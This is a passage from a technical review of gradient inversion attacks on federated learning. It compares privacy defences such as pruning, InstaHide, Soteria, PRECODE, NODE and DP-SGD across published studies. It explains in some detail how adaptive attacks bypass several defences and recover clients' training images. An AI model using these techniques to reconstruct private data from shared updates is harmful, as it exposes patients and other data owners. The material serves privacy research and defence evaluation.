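Researchers build a trade-off curve from two experiments. They train the same model with each defence at several strengths to measure test accuracy, and they attack a few defended updates to get a privacy score for each setting. Each setting gives one point, with accuracy on one axis and the privacy score on the other, and the points for one defence form its curve.

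A point beats another if it is better on one axis and no worse on the other. Suppose defence A keeps 90% accuracy with an SSIM of 0.10, and defence B keeps 89% with an SSIM of 0.20. A is better on both axes, because a lower SSIM means less leakage. If A kept only 88%, neither point would beat the other, and the researcher would have to weaken A until it matched B's accuracy and then compare the SSIM again. Curves can also cross, so that A is better for a hospital that can tolerate losing five points of accuracy and B for one that can tolerate losing only one. A researcher who tests each defence at a single strength can't compare them at matched accuracy or tell whether their curves cross.

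The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, two settings of an attack gave average PSNRs of 25.9 and 27.6 dB over 30 reconstructions each. The standard deviation across reconstructions was about 6.3 dB, so equally good settings would produce a gap at least this large 29% of the time. With ten reconstructions per setting, the gap would have to be about 6 dB to pass the usual significance test. Comparing the settings image by image would detect smaller gaps, since some images are easy to recover under any setting.

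### The 2021 comparison

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Huang, Gupta and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic comparison of defences. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with pruning, MixUp, InstaHide and combinations of these, and averaged accuracy over five runs. They then attacked 50 images with a version of Geiping and colleagues' search, run for 10,000 steps. For each defence, they tried seven weights for the penalty on unnatural images and kept the one that worked best for the attacker.

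They also gave the attacker the private batch's labels and normalisation statistics, which a real server might lack. Many networks internally rescale each batch by its own mean and variance, and an attacker who knows those numbers can reproduce the client's computation exactly. For attacks on MixUp and InstaHide, they also provided the updates from 20 passes through the data, the list of images in each blend, and their proportions.

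The table lists accuracy and LPIPS, where a higher LPIPS means less leakage. "Closest" is the lowest LPIPS among the attacked images and represents the worst case.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Average, batch of 1 | Closest, batch of 1 | Average, batch of 32 | Closest, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.6 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
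| Pruning 99% | 88.6 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MixUp, 4 images | 92.3 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| InstaHide, 4 images | 90.0 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, 6 images | 88.2 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Pruning 90% + MixUp | 91.4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Pruning 90% + InstaHide | 86.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

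In batches of 32, InstaHide with 90% pruning had the highest LPIPS. It had both higher LPIPS and higher accuracy than 99.9% pruning, and even its closest reconstruction was further from the original than the average undefended one. It was four points less accurate than InstaHide alone, so the choice between them depends on how much that accuracy matters. Huang and colleagues preferred the combination because they could still vaguely make out the structure of images under InstaHide alone. With a batch of one, the combination had no clear lead, since InstaHide with six images per blend had about the same LPIPS and was two points more accurate.

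At every strength above 70%, pruning has both lower accuracy and a lower LPIPS in batches of 32 than some other row of the table. Pruning 90% of the entries raised the average LPIPS only from 0.45 to 0.52, but it raised the score of the closest reconstruction from 0.18 to 0.31, so it helped the most exposed images more than the typical one. Huang and colleagues still found the images recognisable at 90% pruning, even though this pruning had stopped Zhu and colleagues' weaker attack.

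Some defences faced a better-informed attacker than others. In batches of 16, MixUp had an average LPIPS of 0.34, compared with 0.45 for no defence, which would mean that MixUp made the leak worse. This is probably because the attacker had updates from 20 passes over the data against MixUp, but only a single update against the undefended model. InstaHide scored well against the same better-informed attacker, so its results are more impressive than they look. However, four of the study's five authors had created InstaHide, and they tested only the weaker version, without public images.

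Huang and colleagues also estimated how much computing time an attacker needs. Recovering one image takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor if the client uses pruning or no defence. Against InstaHide, the attacker has to invert the updates from 50 passes through the data and then work out which blends share an image. The time for this matching step grows with the square of the number of blends. The estimated time was 934 hours for a client with 5,000 images and more than five years for one with 50,000. These figures apply to one known attack, and a faster way to match blends would lower them.

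The 2021 ranking leaves out DP-SGD because most implementations for photographs started from a pretrained model, which made it difficult to compare them fairly with defences that train from scratch. As a result, the ranking includes no defence with a formal privacy guarantee.

### Adding an attack changes the ranking

Ren and Zhang published a larger comparison in November 2026 to test NODE, which adds noise at right angles to the gradient. They simulated three clients that each computed one gradient per round on a batch of 16 images. Their ResNet-18 used sigmoid neurons, whose smooth response makes inversion easier.

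Three of their five attacks search for pixels directly: Zhu and colleagues' original attack, iDLG, and Geiping and colleagues' attack. The other two use image-generating networks. CI-Net adjusts the weights of a large network until the images it generates match the gradient, and DGGI uses a diffusion model.

They included three defences not yet described. Dual gradient pruning (DGP) removes the largest gradient entries as well as the smallest, gradient dropout discards entries at random, and Outpost adapts the amount of noise during training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as average SSIM, where lower means less leakage. The column without CI-Net is calculated from their figures.

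| Defence | Accuracy (%) | All five attacks | Without CI-Net | CI-Net alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 0.546 | 0.436 | 0.987 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3 | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.242 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.165 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.004 | 85.1 | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.293 |
| DGP | 89.5 | 0.205 | 0.054 | 0.808 |
| Pruning 90% | 89.7 | 0.220 | 0.062 | 0.851 |
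| Outpost | 61.7 | 0.240 | 0.065 | 0.940 |
| Soteria | 89.2 | 0.250 | 0.209 | 0.412 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.001 | 87.1 | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.944 |

With all five attacks included, NODE at a cosine of 0.2 has higher accuracy and lower SSIM than every other defence. Without the CI-Net attack, DGP has the lowest SSIM, NODE and ordinary pruning are close behind, and gradient dropout falls from third place to seventh. The SSIM differences among the first five are then about 0.01, far less than the variation between images. NODE's advantage over DGP and pruning therefore comes from its results against CI-Net and an accuracy lead of less than a point.

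The results for pruning show why CI-Net matters. Pruning seemed to give complete protection against the three pixel searches, with an SSIM of 0.02 to 0.04, but under CI-Net its SSIM was 0.85. The pixel searches were weak even against undefended updates, scoring only 0.38 to 0.47, while CI-Net scored 0.99.

An attacker can choose the best method available, so the most successful attack on each defence is a better measure than the average. By that standard, NODE at 0.1 protects best, with a score of 0.156, followed by gradient dropout at 0.220 and NODE at 0.2 at 0.242. Pruning and DGP both exceed 0.8. The 0.156 comes from DGGI and may not reflect any leak. Five of the nine defended settings, including pruning and Outpost, scored between 0.15 and 0.17 under DGGI, and such similar scores across different defences probably come from the diffusion model's prior. Running DGGI without a client's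 update would have settled the question, but Ren and Zhang did not do this.

They did vary NODE's strength, which gives it a real trade-off curve:

| Cosine with the true gradient | Noise length, relative to the gradient | Accuracy (%) | SSIM under CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 90.7 | 0.561 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 90.3 | 0.242 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 89.3 | 0.079 |

NODE gives almost no protection at 0.7, but from there a loss of about two points of accuracy brings nearly all of the available protection. The accuracy comparison includes pruning only at 90%, although Ren and Zhang also attacked models with 99% pruning. Those results use a different score, the feature similarity index (FSIM), which compares low-level features such as edges and also equals 1 for identical images. Under CI-Net on CIFAR-10, the FSIM was nearly the same for 99% pruning (0.660) and NODE at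 0.2 (0.652). Without the accuracy at 99% pruning, readers can't tell which is the better defence.

FSIM and SSIM also give conflicting results for the other defences. For Soteria under CI-Net, SSIM fell from 0.987 to 0.412, but FSIM stayed at 0.986, the same as with no defence. Outpost's SSIM of 0.940 indicates a nearly perfect copy, but its FSIM of 0.635 was lower than NODE's at the 0.2 setting. A nearly perfect copy should score highly on both metrics, so the SSIM and FSIM results may not come from the same reconstructions.

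Results also differ on other datasets. On chest X-rays, NODE at 0.2 kept 89.8% accuracy, against 91.2% undefended. Gradient dropout and the stronger DP-SGD setting resisted CI-Net better but lowered accuracy by five to six points. Soteria gave no protection against CI-Net there, with an SSIM of 0.96. Outpost kept 87.9% accuracy on X-rays but only 61.7% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its settings suited only the X-rays. For ImageNet, Ren and Zhang report SSIM but no accuracy, so those results don't show the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

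*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026) describes another defence that looks adequate until the attack improves. It attacks a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, in which clients train only a small set of added weights. The baseline attack is GIAS, the generator-based method of Jeon and colleagues. In the improved version, the server also has clients train the weights that record each patch's position, which helps the attacker put the patches in the right order.

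Without a defence, the average SSIM on CIFAR-10 was 0.34 for GIAS and 0.79 for the improved attack. Clipping each update to a length of 4 lowered these only slightly, to 0.30 and 0.77. This is expected, because clipping shortens an update without changing its direction, and both attacks compare only directions. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the improved attack's SSIM to 0.31, and ten times as much noise cut it to 0.03. The paper also plots PSNR against accuracy over a full training run, and stronger perturbation lowered both.

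### Which accuracy the defence has to match

Guo and colleagues report that HyperFL++, in which clients share only a network that generates weights, is usually more accurate than ordinary federated averaging. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, it reached 71.8% accuracy against 70.0% for federated averaging. Three differential privacy methods with ε = 4 reached 29%, 51% and 52%. HyperFL++ also needed 42 rounds instead of 123 to reach 95% of federated averaging's final accuracy.

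Most of a client's images come from three classes, so HyperFL++'s personal models have an easier task than a shared model. It is therefore fairer to compare HyperFL++ with undefended methods that also personalise. Guo and colleagues tested two of these, and over eight tests HyperFL++'s accuracy ranged from 5.3 points below the better one to 2.5 points above it. It was furthest behind on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, where its accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 80.1% for the better personalised method and 76.2% for federated averaging.

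The DP methods were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for the server to add the noise, but Guo and colleagues had the clients add it to protect against the server itself. With 20 clients, this makes the noise in the average about 4.5 times as large at the same ε. The low accuracies therefore reflect DP with neither a trusted server nor secure aggregation.

The defences tied on privacy in this comparison. Guo and colleagues attacked 50 images, one at a time, using only Geiping and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, the attack achieved a PSNR of 16.2 dB against federated averaging, and between 7.9 and 9.8 dB against HyperFL++, its predecessor and the three DP methods. A flat grey image would typically get about 12 dB, so the attack failed against all the defences, and the small differences in their scores can't rank them. The only large difference was in LPIPS, at 0.77 for HyperFL++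 and about 0.3 for the others, and PSNR and SSIM showed no similar gap.

Zhang and colleagues compared CENSOR, which sends a direction at right angles to the gradient, with four other defences on privacy but not on accuracy. CENSOR and undefended training both ended near 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 rounds. One of the four defences was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which had badly damaged accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' test, so CENSOR would probably have been much more accurate. Its accuracy relative to pruning or Soteria is harder to guess.

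CENSOR's accuracy may also come from gaps in its protection. In the published algorithm, the client tries 20 random directions and sends the true gradient unless one of them lowers the loss. Sending the true gradient lets training continue normally but leaves the data exposed. In one test, the attacker still recovered meaningful images when the client tried one or five directions, but not when it tried ten or more. Ren and Zhang also report an error in CENSOR's defence function that leaves the update partly aligned with the true gradient. They found that training may fail once they correct the error.

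CENSOR scored well on privacy. Against GIFD, a generator-based attack, its SSIM on ImageNet photographs was 0.009, compared with 0.43 for Soteria and 0.45 with no defence. Soteria did nearly as well as CENSOR against the two attacks that search for pixels directly, so Soteria's ranking depends on whether the attacker uses a generator, as pruning's did in Ren and Zhang's tests.

Pixel error and SSIM gave conflicting results under one attack, GGL, which infers the image's label and generates a typical member of that class that need not resemble the client's image. On ImageNet, pixel error was lower with CENSOR than with no defence (0.042 against 0.045), which suggests more leakage, but SSIM was also lower (0.009 against 0.075), which suggests less.

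### Five protocols side by side

| Study | Model | Data attacked | Images attacked | Attacks | Scores | DP baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 50, in batches of 1, 16 and 32 | One pixel search | LPIPS, average and closest | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 (CENSOR) | ResNet-18, untrained | ImageNet, faces, CIFAR-10 | 10 per dataset, mostly one at a time | Two pixel searches, three with generators | MSE, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | One noise level, no ε |
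| Guo and colleagues, 2026 (HyperFL++) | Small convolutional networks | Handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 | 50, one at a time | One pixel search | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | Three methods, ε = 4 |
| Ren and Zhang, 2026 (NODE) | ResNet-18 with sigmoid neurons | CIFAR-10, X-rays, ImageNet | Not stated; training batches of 16 | Three pixel searches, two with generators | SSIM, FSIM | Two noise levels, no ε |
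| *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, 2026 | Pretrained vision transformer, small added weights | CIFAR-10 | 10, three attempts each | One with a generator, in two versions | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | Two noise levels, no ε |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even when the attack and the dataset are the same. Three of the papers report SSIM for Geiping and colleagues' attack on undefended CIFAR-10 updates. Zhang and colleagues got 0.81, Guo and colleagues 0.64, and Ren and Zhang 0.47. In Guo and colleagues' results, an attack that failed completely still scored 0.28, but in Ren and Zhang's, failed attacks score about 0.03, so a score near 0.28 means that the attacker recovered something.

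Reported running times are also inconsistent. Ren and Zhang measured 9,349 seconds per pass through the data with Soteria and 84 seconds without it, while Zhang and colleagues put Soteria's overhead at 0.3%, so the two studies must have timed different things.

Since 2021, researchers have added generator-based attacks, more datasets, pretrained models, clients with dissimilar data and DP baselines to these comparisons. The generator-based attacks made the largest difference, because they revealed weaknesses in defences that had looked safe against pixel searches. Three of the four later papers describe their DP baselines only by the amount of noise. Without ε, a reader can't tell whether a DP-SGD result in Ren and Zhang's table reflects a strong guarantee or practically none.

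Huang and colleagues varied the strength of several defences, tuned the attack to each one, and reported the closest reconstruction as well as the average. None of the later defence papers does all three. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of four attempts on each image, which favours the attacker, but they averaged over only ten images. In all four defence papers, the best-performing defence is one that some or all of the authors had designed, while its rivals were mostly tested at one or two fixed settings.

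## Do the defences hold when the attack is adapted to them?

An attack can fail on a defended update because the update no longer contains the private information, or because the attacker's search did not find it. Only the first protects the client, since a server can store the update and try a better search later.

If the server learns only that two private inputs add up to (1.0, 1.0), it lacks the information to recover them, and more computing power would not help. The inputs could be (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1), or any other pair with that sum. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a simple linear model leaks in this way.

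Pruning can make a search fail even when the remaining gradients still reveal the input. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.9) and the first layer has two neurons, with bias gradients of 0.5 and 1. The weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.45 for the first neuron and 0.2 and 0.9 for the second, and the client sets the smallest, 0.1, to zero. If a search treats that zero as a real gradient, the first neuron implies a first pixel of 0 and the second implies 0.2, and the best compromise is 0.16. An attacker who knows about the pruning can ignore the zero and recover 0.2 exactly from the second neuron.

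Liu and colleagues note that an evaluation with one fixed attack cannot distinguish between these two explanations. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, can at least reveal when the search has failed.

### What the best possible attacker would do

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, worked out what the strongest attack looks like in general. They describe a defence by p(g | x), the probability that a client with image x sends the update g. The prior, p(x), is how likely the image was before the attacker saw anything. If the attacker has to come very close to the original, the best guess is the x that maximises

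log p(g | x) + log p(x)

This has the same form as the search objective described earlier, with the gradient distance replacing the first term and the penalty on unnatural images replacing the second. Squared distance is the right choice if the client adds Gaussian noise, but against any other defence it gives the attacker the wrong objective.

Balunović and colleagues tested an attack matched to a defence that sets a random half of the gradient entries to zero and then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 images at the start of training, the matched attack reached a PSNR of 20.7 dB, compared with 16.6 dB for an attack using squared distance and 18.7 dB for one using cosine distance. They tuned each attack over roughly 500 settings, so the gap does not come from poorly tuned baselines. With Gaussian noise alone, the matched attack and the squared-distance attack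 tied, as the theory predicts.

### Soteria, ATS and PRECODE

Balunović and colleagues then attacked three published defences that had resisted the attacks of Zhu and colleagues or Geiping and colleagues. One of them, Soteria, alters the gradient of a single layer. The adapted attack ignores that layer and matches the gradients of all the others. An attacker who doesn't know which layer the client altered can try leaving out each in turn. The altered layer held about 80% of the weights in the test network, but the remaining gradients were still enough for close reconstructions.

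ATS (automatic transformation search), which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains on heavily altered images. It looks for sequences of three to six alterations that keep the model accurate and make the trained network hard to invert. Balunović and colleagues recovered large parts of the images by running an existing attack, from Geiping and colleagues, during the first 1,000 training steps. At that stage the network's weights are nearly random, and such a network leaks more about any input.

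PRECODE places a random bottleneck near the end of the network. In a fully connected network, the client still sends the first layer's gradients unaltered, so the attacker can recover the input by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. The reconstructions had a PSNR above 150 dB, which means a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁵, little more than rounding error.

The attacks on Soteria and ATS worked best early in training and weakened as it went on. A defence tested only on a trained model can therefore look much safer than it is. A hospital that takes part in every round sends updates in the early ones too, and the server needs only one update that it can attack successfully. Balunović and colleagues recommend testing defences throughout training. Their attacks on Soteria and ATS used one image at a time and fairly small networks.

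In *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (2022), PRECODE's designers, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, later examined why it had seemed to work. They note that removing the bias weights stops the division attack without hurting accuracy, which leaves the search as the main threat. The bottleneck makes a new random draw at every step of the search, so the gradients of the bottleneck and the layers after it keep changing direction. Some of these gradients were also almost ten times as large as the rest, so they dominated the comparison and the search never converged.

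Scheliga and colleagues then ignored those layers and matched only the earlier ones. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, SSIM rose from 0.01 to 1.00, the same as with no defence. The search needed 3.3 times as many steps, so PRECODE slowed the attack but did not make the reconstruction any less accurate.

The result for convolutional networks is less clear. On ResNet-18, the adapted attack reached an SSIM of 0.16 on CIFAR-10. But it reached only 0.56 on the undefended network, while the later CI-Net attack reached 0.99 on an undefended ResNet-18 with smoother neurons. The low score could therefore be due to PRECODE's protection, a weak search, or both.

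Scheliga and colleagues proposed keeping the bottleneck and adding noise only to the layers before it. In the fully connected network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave an SSIM of 0.17 and an accuracy of 59.6%. The same noise on every layer, without the bottleneck, gave an SSIM of 0.63 and an accuracy of 59.8%. The bottleneck helps because it forces the attacker to do without the later layers, and the noise removes information from the remaining ones.

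### Compression and noise

Some systems compress updates to save network traffic, by rounding the entries or sending only the largest, and early experiments suggested that this also protected privacy. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* describes an attack that handles compression by reducing the number of unknowns. The attacker adjusts a small version of the image, enlarges it, and compares the enlarged image's gradient with the update. For a 224-by-224 colour image, halving the width and height cuts the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 37,632. A pretrained network can then clean up the reconstructed image.

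The researchers report that rounding, dropping small entries and adding noise all left clients vulnerable, as did several existing defences. They conclude that designers should not rely on compression to provide privacy. The clean-up network may invent detail, so the attack's results need to be compared with the prior-only baseline described earlier.

Noise is harder to get around than PRECODE. A common way to attack a randomised defence is to simulate it many times and average the results. Luo, Yau and Song (2025) report in *SVDefense* that this does not help against added noise. If the attack scores candidates by squared distance, the simulated noise averages to zero and so adds the same constant to every candidate's score, which doesn't change their ranking.

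The attacker can still use a better prior. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model for this. At each step the model predicts a clean image, the attacker computes that image's gradient, and the mismatch with the noisy update steers the next step. They attacked a small convolutional network trained on celebrity faces:

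| Variance of the added noise | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1 |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 |
| 0.001 | 24.1 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 |

A flat grey image typically gets about 12 dB, so the diffusion attack gained little at a noise variance of 0.01 and nothing at 0.1. The best earlier attack reached 13.9 dB at 0.01, 1.1 dB less than the diffusion attack. Weaker noise matters more to clients, because a variance of 0.01 cut accuracy by 31 points in Zhu and colleagues' test. At the lower levels a client might accept, the diffusion attack recovers a good likeness.

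These figures also favour the attacker. With noisy updates, the reconstructions improved and then got worse as the process began to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the best moment, which a real attacker could not identify without the original. The diffusion model had also trained on other faces, and there is no score for the model working without the updates, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from that training.

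Against an undefended ResNet-18, the same attack reached only 10.8 dB on faces, so any defence tested on that network with this attack would appear to work. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by starting from a stronger attack that recovers the client's exact normalisation statistics. If that attack also fails, there is better evidence that the network itself resists inversion.

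### Beaten defences as baselines

In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested CENSOR, PRECODE, pruning, Soteria and dual gradient pruning (DGP) on handwritten digits, using the settings each defence's designers recommend. They found that an honest-but-curious server could bypass all five by making practical changes to existing attacks. Earlier adaptive attacks had often needed stronger assumptions, such as access to the distribution of the private data.

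Luo and colleagues conclude that a defence should change every entry of the gradient irreversibly. Their own method splits a layer's gradient, a table of numbers, into a sum of simpler tables, each the product of two lists, and the client keeps only the strongest few. For a single image, the gradient of a fully connected layer is already one such table, the neurons' bias gradients times the inputs. Discarding the weaker tables would not, by itself, change this gradient, so the method should work better for clients whose updates combine many images.

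Newer papers still use the older defences as baselines. *ARES* (2026) tests a new attack against ATS. Ren and Zhang compare NODE with Soteria, pruning and DGP, but they run the same five attacks on every defence without adapting the attacks to each one.

The comparison did not adapt CI-Net to Soteria, which probably makes Soteria look safer than it is. Soteria alters only the last layer there, which in a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,130 of 11.2 million weights. An attacker who ignored that layer would still have more than 99.9% of the gradient unaltered. An adapted version of CI-Net would probably raise its SSIM against Soteria from 0.41 to nearly the undefended level. That would widen NODE's lead over Soteria, but NODE did not face an adapted attack either.

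### The same problem in finished models

Researchers who study model inversion, which works from the finished model, have run into the same problem. Most recent defences had faced one standard attack with its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, replaced that attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier identified as the right person, for a ResNet-152 trained on the FaceScrub face dataset:

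| Model | Standard attack (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| MixUp training | 48.8 | 90.6 |

Under the adapted attacks, measured leakage rose by factors ranging from 1.16 for BiDO to 6.59 for NegLS. The defences with the strongest reported privacy had some of the largest increases. NegLS weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows, and one of the replacement loss functions keeps them usable. Of eight practical defences, NegLS leaked the least under the standard attack and the fifth least under the adapted ones.

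The ratios exaggerate the pattern somewhat. Leakage from the undefended model started at 82.3%, so it could rise by a factor of only 1.2 before reaching 100%, whereas leakage from NegLS could have risen by a factor of 9.5. But leakage from NegLS also rose by more percentage points, 59 against 15 for the undefended model, so the different starting levels don't fully explain the pattern. The pattern also varies by dataset. On CelebA, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

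Ho and colleagues found that a classifier can accept images that do not resemble the target, and a more aggressive search might produce more of them. Smith and colleagues also measured the distance between reconstructions and real photographs in the features of a face-recognition network. For NegLS, this distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80 under the adapted attack, which suggests that the attack did recover more of the face. Measured leakage also depends heavily on the choice of classifier. When they rescored the standard attack's images with a classifier trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to an image, leakage fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model and rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for a model whose training was similar to the classifier's.

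### Large noise that hides little

A defence can add a lot of noise and still leave the update informative. If a client adds noise ten times as long as its gradient, spread evenly over 11.2 million entries, the noise along any one direction is typically about 0.003 times the gradient's length (10/√11,200,000).

Now suppose the attacker has a list of images and wants to know which one the client used. The server has the model, so it can compute each image's gradient and measure how far the update extends along it. In units of the true gradient's length, the correct image scores 1 ± 0.003, and an unrelated image, whose gradient is at right angles to the true one, scores 0 ± 0.003. Among a million unrelated images, the highest score would be about 0.015. Even an image whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the true one would be more than seven standard deviations away.

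Larger batches do not prevent this. If the client averages equal-length gradients from 16 unrelated images, each of the 16 scores about 0.25. Real gradients often point in similar directions, especially within a class, so wrong candidates would score above 0, but the noise is still far too small to hide the difference.

Reconstructing an image is much harder than identifying it from a list of candidates, because the attacker must search among all possible pictures. The search can therefore fail on an update that would still let an attacker with such a list confirm which patient's scan a hospital used.

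### Does NODE have the same privacy budget as DP-SGD?

The example describes NODE at its strongest tested setting, a cosine of 0.1, where the noise is 9.9 times as long as the gradient. Under Ren and Zhang's theorem, this is equivalent to DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 9.9/b, where no example's gradient can be more than b times as long as the average.

Ren and Zhang's proof sets the clipping limit C to b times the length of the average gradient, sets σC equal to the total length of NODE's noise, and solves for σ. But in DP-SGD, σC is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, and the total length of the noise is about √d times larger for d entries. Ren and Zhang themselves use σC as the per-entry standard deviation when they derive a safety bound for DP-SGD.

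If NODE's noise is spread over 11.2 million entries, the noise multiplier is about 0.003/b. Averaging over a batch of 16 reduces each example's influence and raises the multiplier to about 0.05/b. Because b cannot be less than 1, the privacy loss ρ is at least 220 for a single round, which is practically no protection. With the claimed multiplier, ρ would be 0.005.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes Gaussian noise whose size does not depend on the data. NODE scales its noise to the gradient, so the true gradient always has a cosine of exactly 0.1 with the update and is exactly a tenth as long as the update. If the client trains on one image, an attacker can test a candidate by checking both equalities. The correct image always passes, and an image with a different gradient almost never does. An outcome that is certain with one record and practically impossible with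 another satisfies differential privacy only if δ is about 1, which gives no meaningful protection.

Ren and Zhang also offer a separate safety condition. They show that if the noise is large, any image whose gradient equals the noisy update must be far from the original. They assume that every possible update is the gradient of some image. That cannot hold for a smooth network with 11.2 million weights and images of 3,072 values, because the images produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. An attacker who knows about the noise would look for the image that best explains the update and would not need an exact match. NODE's low scores under CI-Net are therefore evidence about CI-Net's search, and the paper proves no limit on what other attackers can learn.

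### Bounds that hold for every attacker

A lower bound on reconstruction error covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it measures missing information directly. Liu and colleagues derived such bounds for two-layer networks with random weights. For inputs with d values, m hidden neurons and a batch of B examples, they give two limits, up to smaller factors:

a known attack achieves an error of at most B√(d/m)

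no attack can do better than s√(d/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient. Both limits fall as the network gets wider, because more neurons give the attacker more measurements of the same input. Clipping alone does not weaken the known attack. Dropout switches off random neurons, which has the same effect as narrowing the network, so keeping a quarter of the neurons doubles both limits. Liu and colleagues give a lower limit for pruning but no attack with a proven error, so how much protection pruning provides remains unknown.

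For real networks, Liu and colleagues had to rely on experiments, and took the most successful of four attacks in each setting. They report the root-mean-square error of the reconstructed images, where higher means less leakage. With batches of eight images and noise of standard deviation 0.001, their own attack had an error of 0.19 and an attack by a malicious server had 0.16, the same as the best result against clipping alone. Geiping and colleagues' search had an error of 0.30 at this noise level and 0.31 with a hundred times as much noise, so judged by that attack alone, the weak noise seemed to protect about as well as the strong noise.

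By this measure, pruning 99% of the entries was better than noise of 0.1, with a higher error (0.29 against 0.24) and a lower final training loss (0.73 against 1.54). Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning was the strongest defence they had tested, but asked others to add more attacks. More attacks are useful because the best of several known attacks can only reveal a minimum amount of leakage. In Ren and Zhang's later results, for example, CI-Net inverted 90% pruning with an SSIM of 0.85.

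*Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, by Chen, Gürsoy and Lei, gives a bound that applies to deeper networks. If the input has n values and the client adds independent Gaussian noise with variance vᵢ to gradient entry gᵢ, then for any attacker

average total squared error ≥ n² / (average of Σ ‖∇ₓgᵢ‖²/vᵢ + n·λ)

The term ∇ₓgᵢ measures how strongly the entry responds to changes in the input, and λ measures how informative the prior is. In the two-pixel example, suppose the bias gradient is known to be 0.5, the prior is uninformative, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum is 2 × 0.25/0.01 = 50, so the bound is 4/50 = 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 per pixel. An attacker who divides the noisy weight gradients by 0.5 gets exactly this error. With 100 such neurons, the typical error at the bound falls to 0.02 per pixel, because the attacker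 can average out the noise.

The bound also shows which gradient entries should get the most noise. Chen, Gürsoy and Lei measure the harm to training by the variance that the noise adds to the change in loss, the sum of gᵢ²vᵢ. The best variance for each entry is then proportional to ‖∇ₓgᵢ‖/|gᵢ|, its sensitivity to the input divided by its size. For example, an entry with a gradient of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.5 should get 25 times the variance of one with a gradient of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.1. For the same harm to training, this raises the error bound about 6.8 times compared with equal noise, if the prior reveals nothing. In experiments on image classification, they report better protection and better utility than with ordinary noise or pruning. But if a client shapes the noise to its own images, the noise depends on private data, and the usual DP accounting no longer applies.

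The bound can also be loose. It treats the information in the gradient as if it were spread evenly over the pixels. If an update revealed a photograph's background almost perfectly, the bound would be close to zero even if the update revealed nothing about the face. The bound assumes that the possible images vary continuously, so it does not apply to an attacker choosing from a list of known scans.

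## How close are the test conditions to real deployments?

Researchers test defences in simulated federations, where attacks are usually easier than they would be against phones or hospitals. In 2025 and 2026, four research groups examined how much this matters, and they disagree.

### Conditions that help the attacker

In many tests, the attacker tries to reconstruct one small image at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 unknown values, and a 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528. With a batch of 16 such photographs, the attacker has to find 2.4 million values and separate 16 gradients that the client has averaged. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that once a batch has more unknown values than the model has weights, a different batch can produce the same gradient. For the 11.2-million-parameter model in the earlier examples, this would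 happen at about 75 photographs. The practical limit is much lower, and their attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30.

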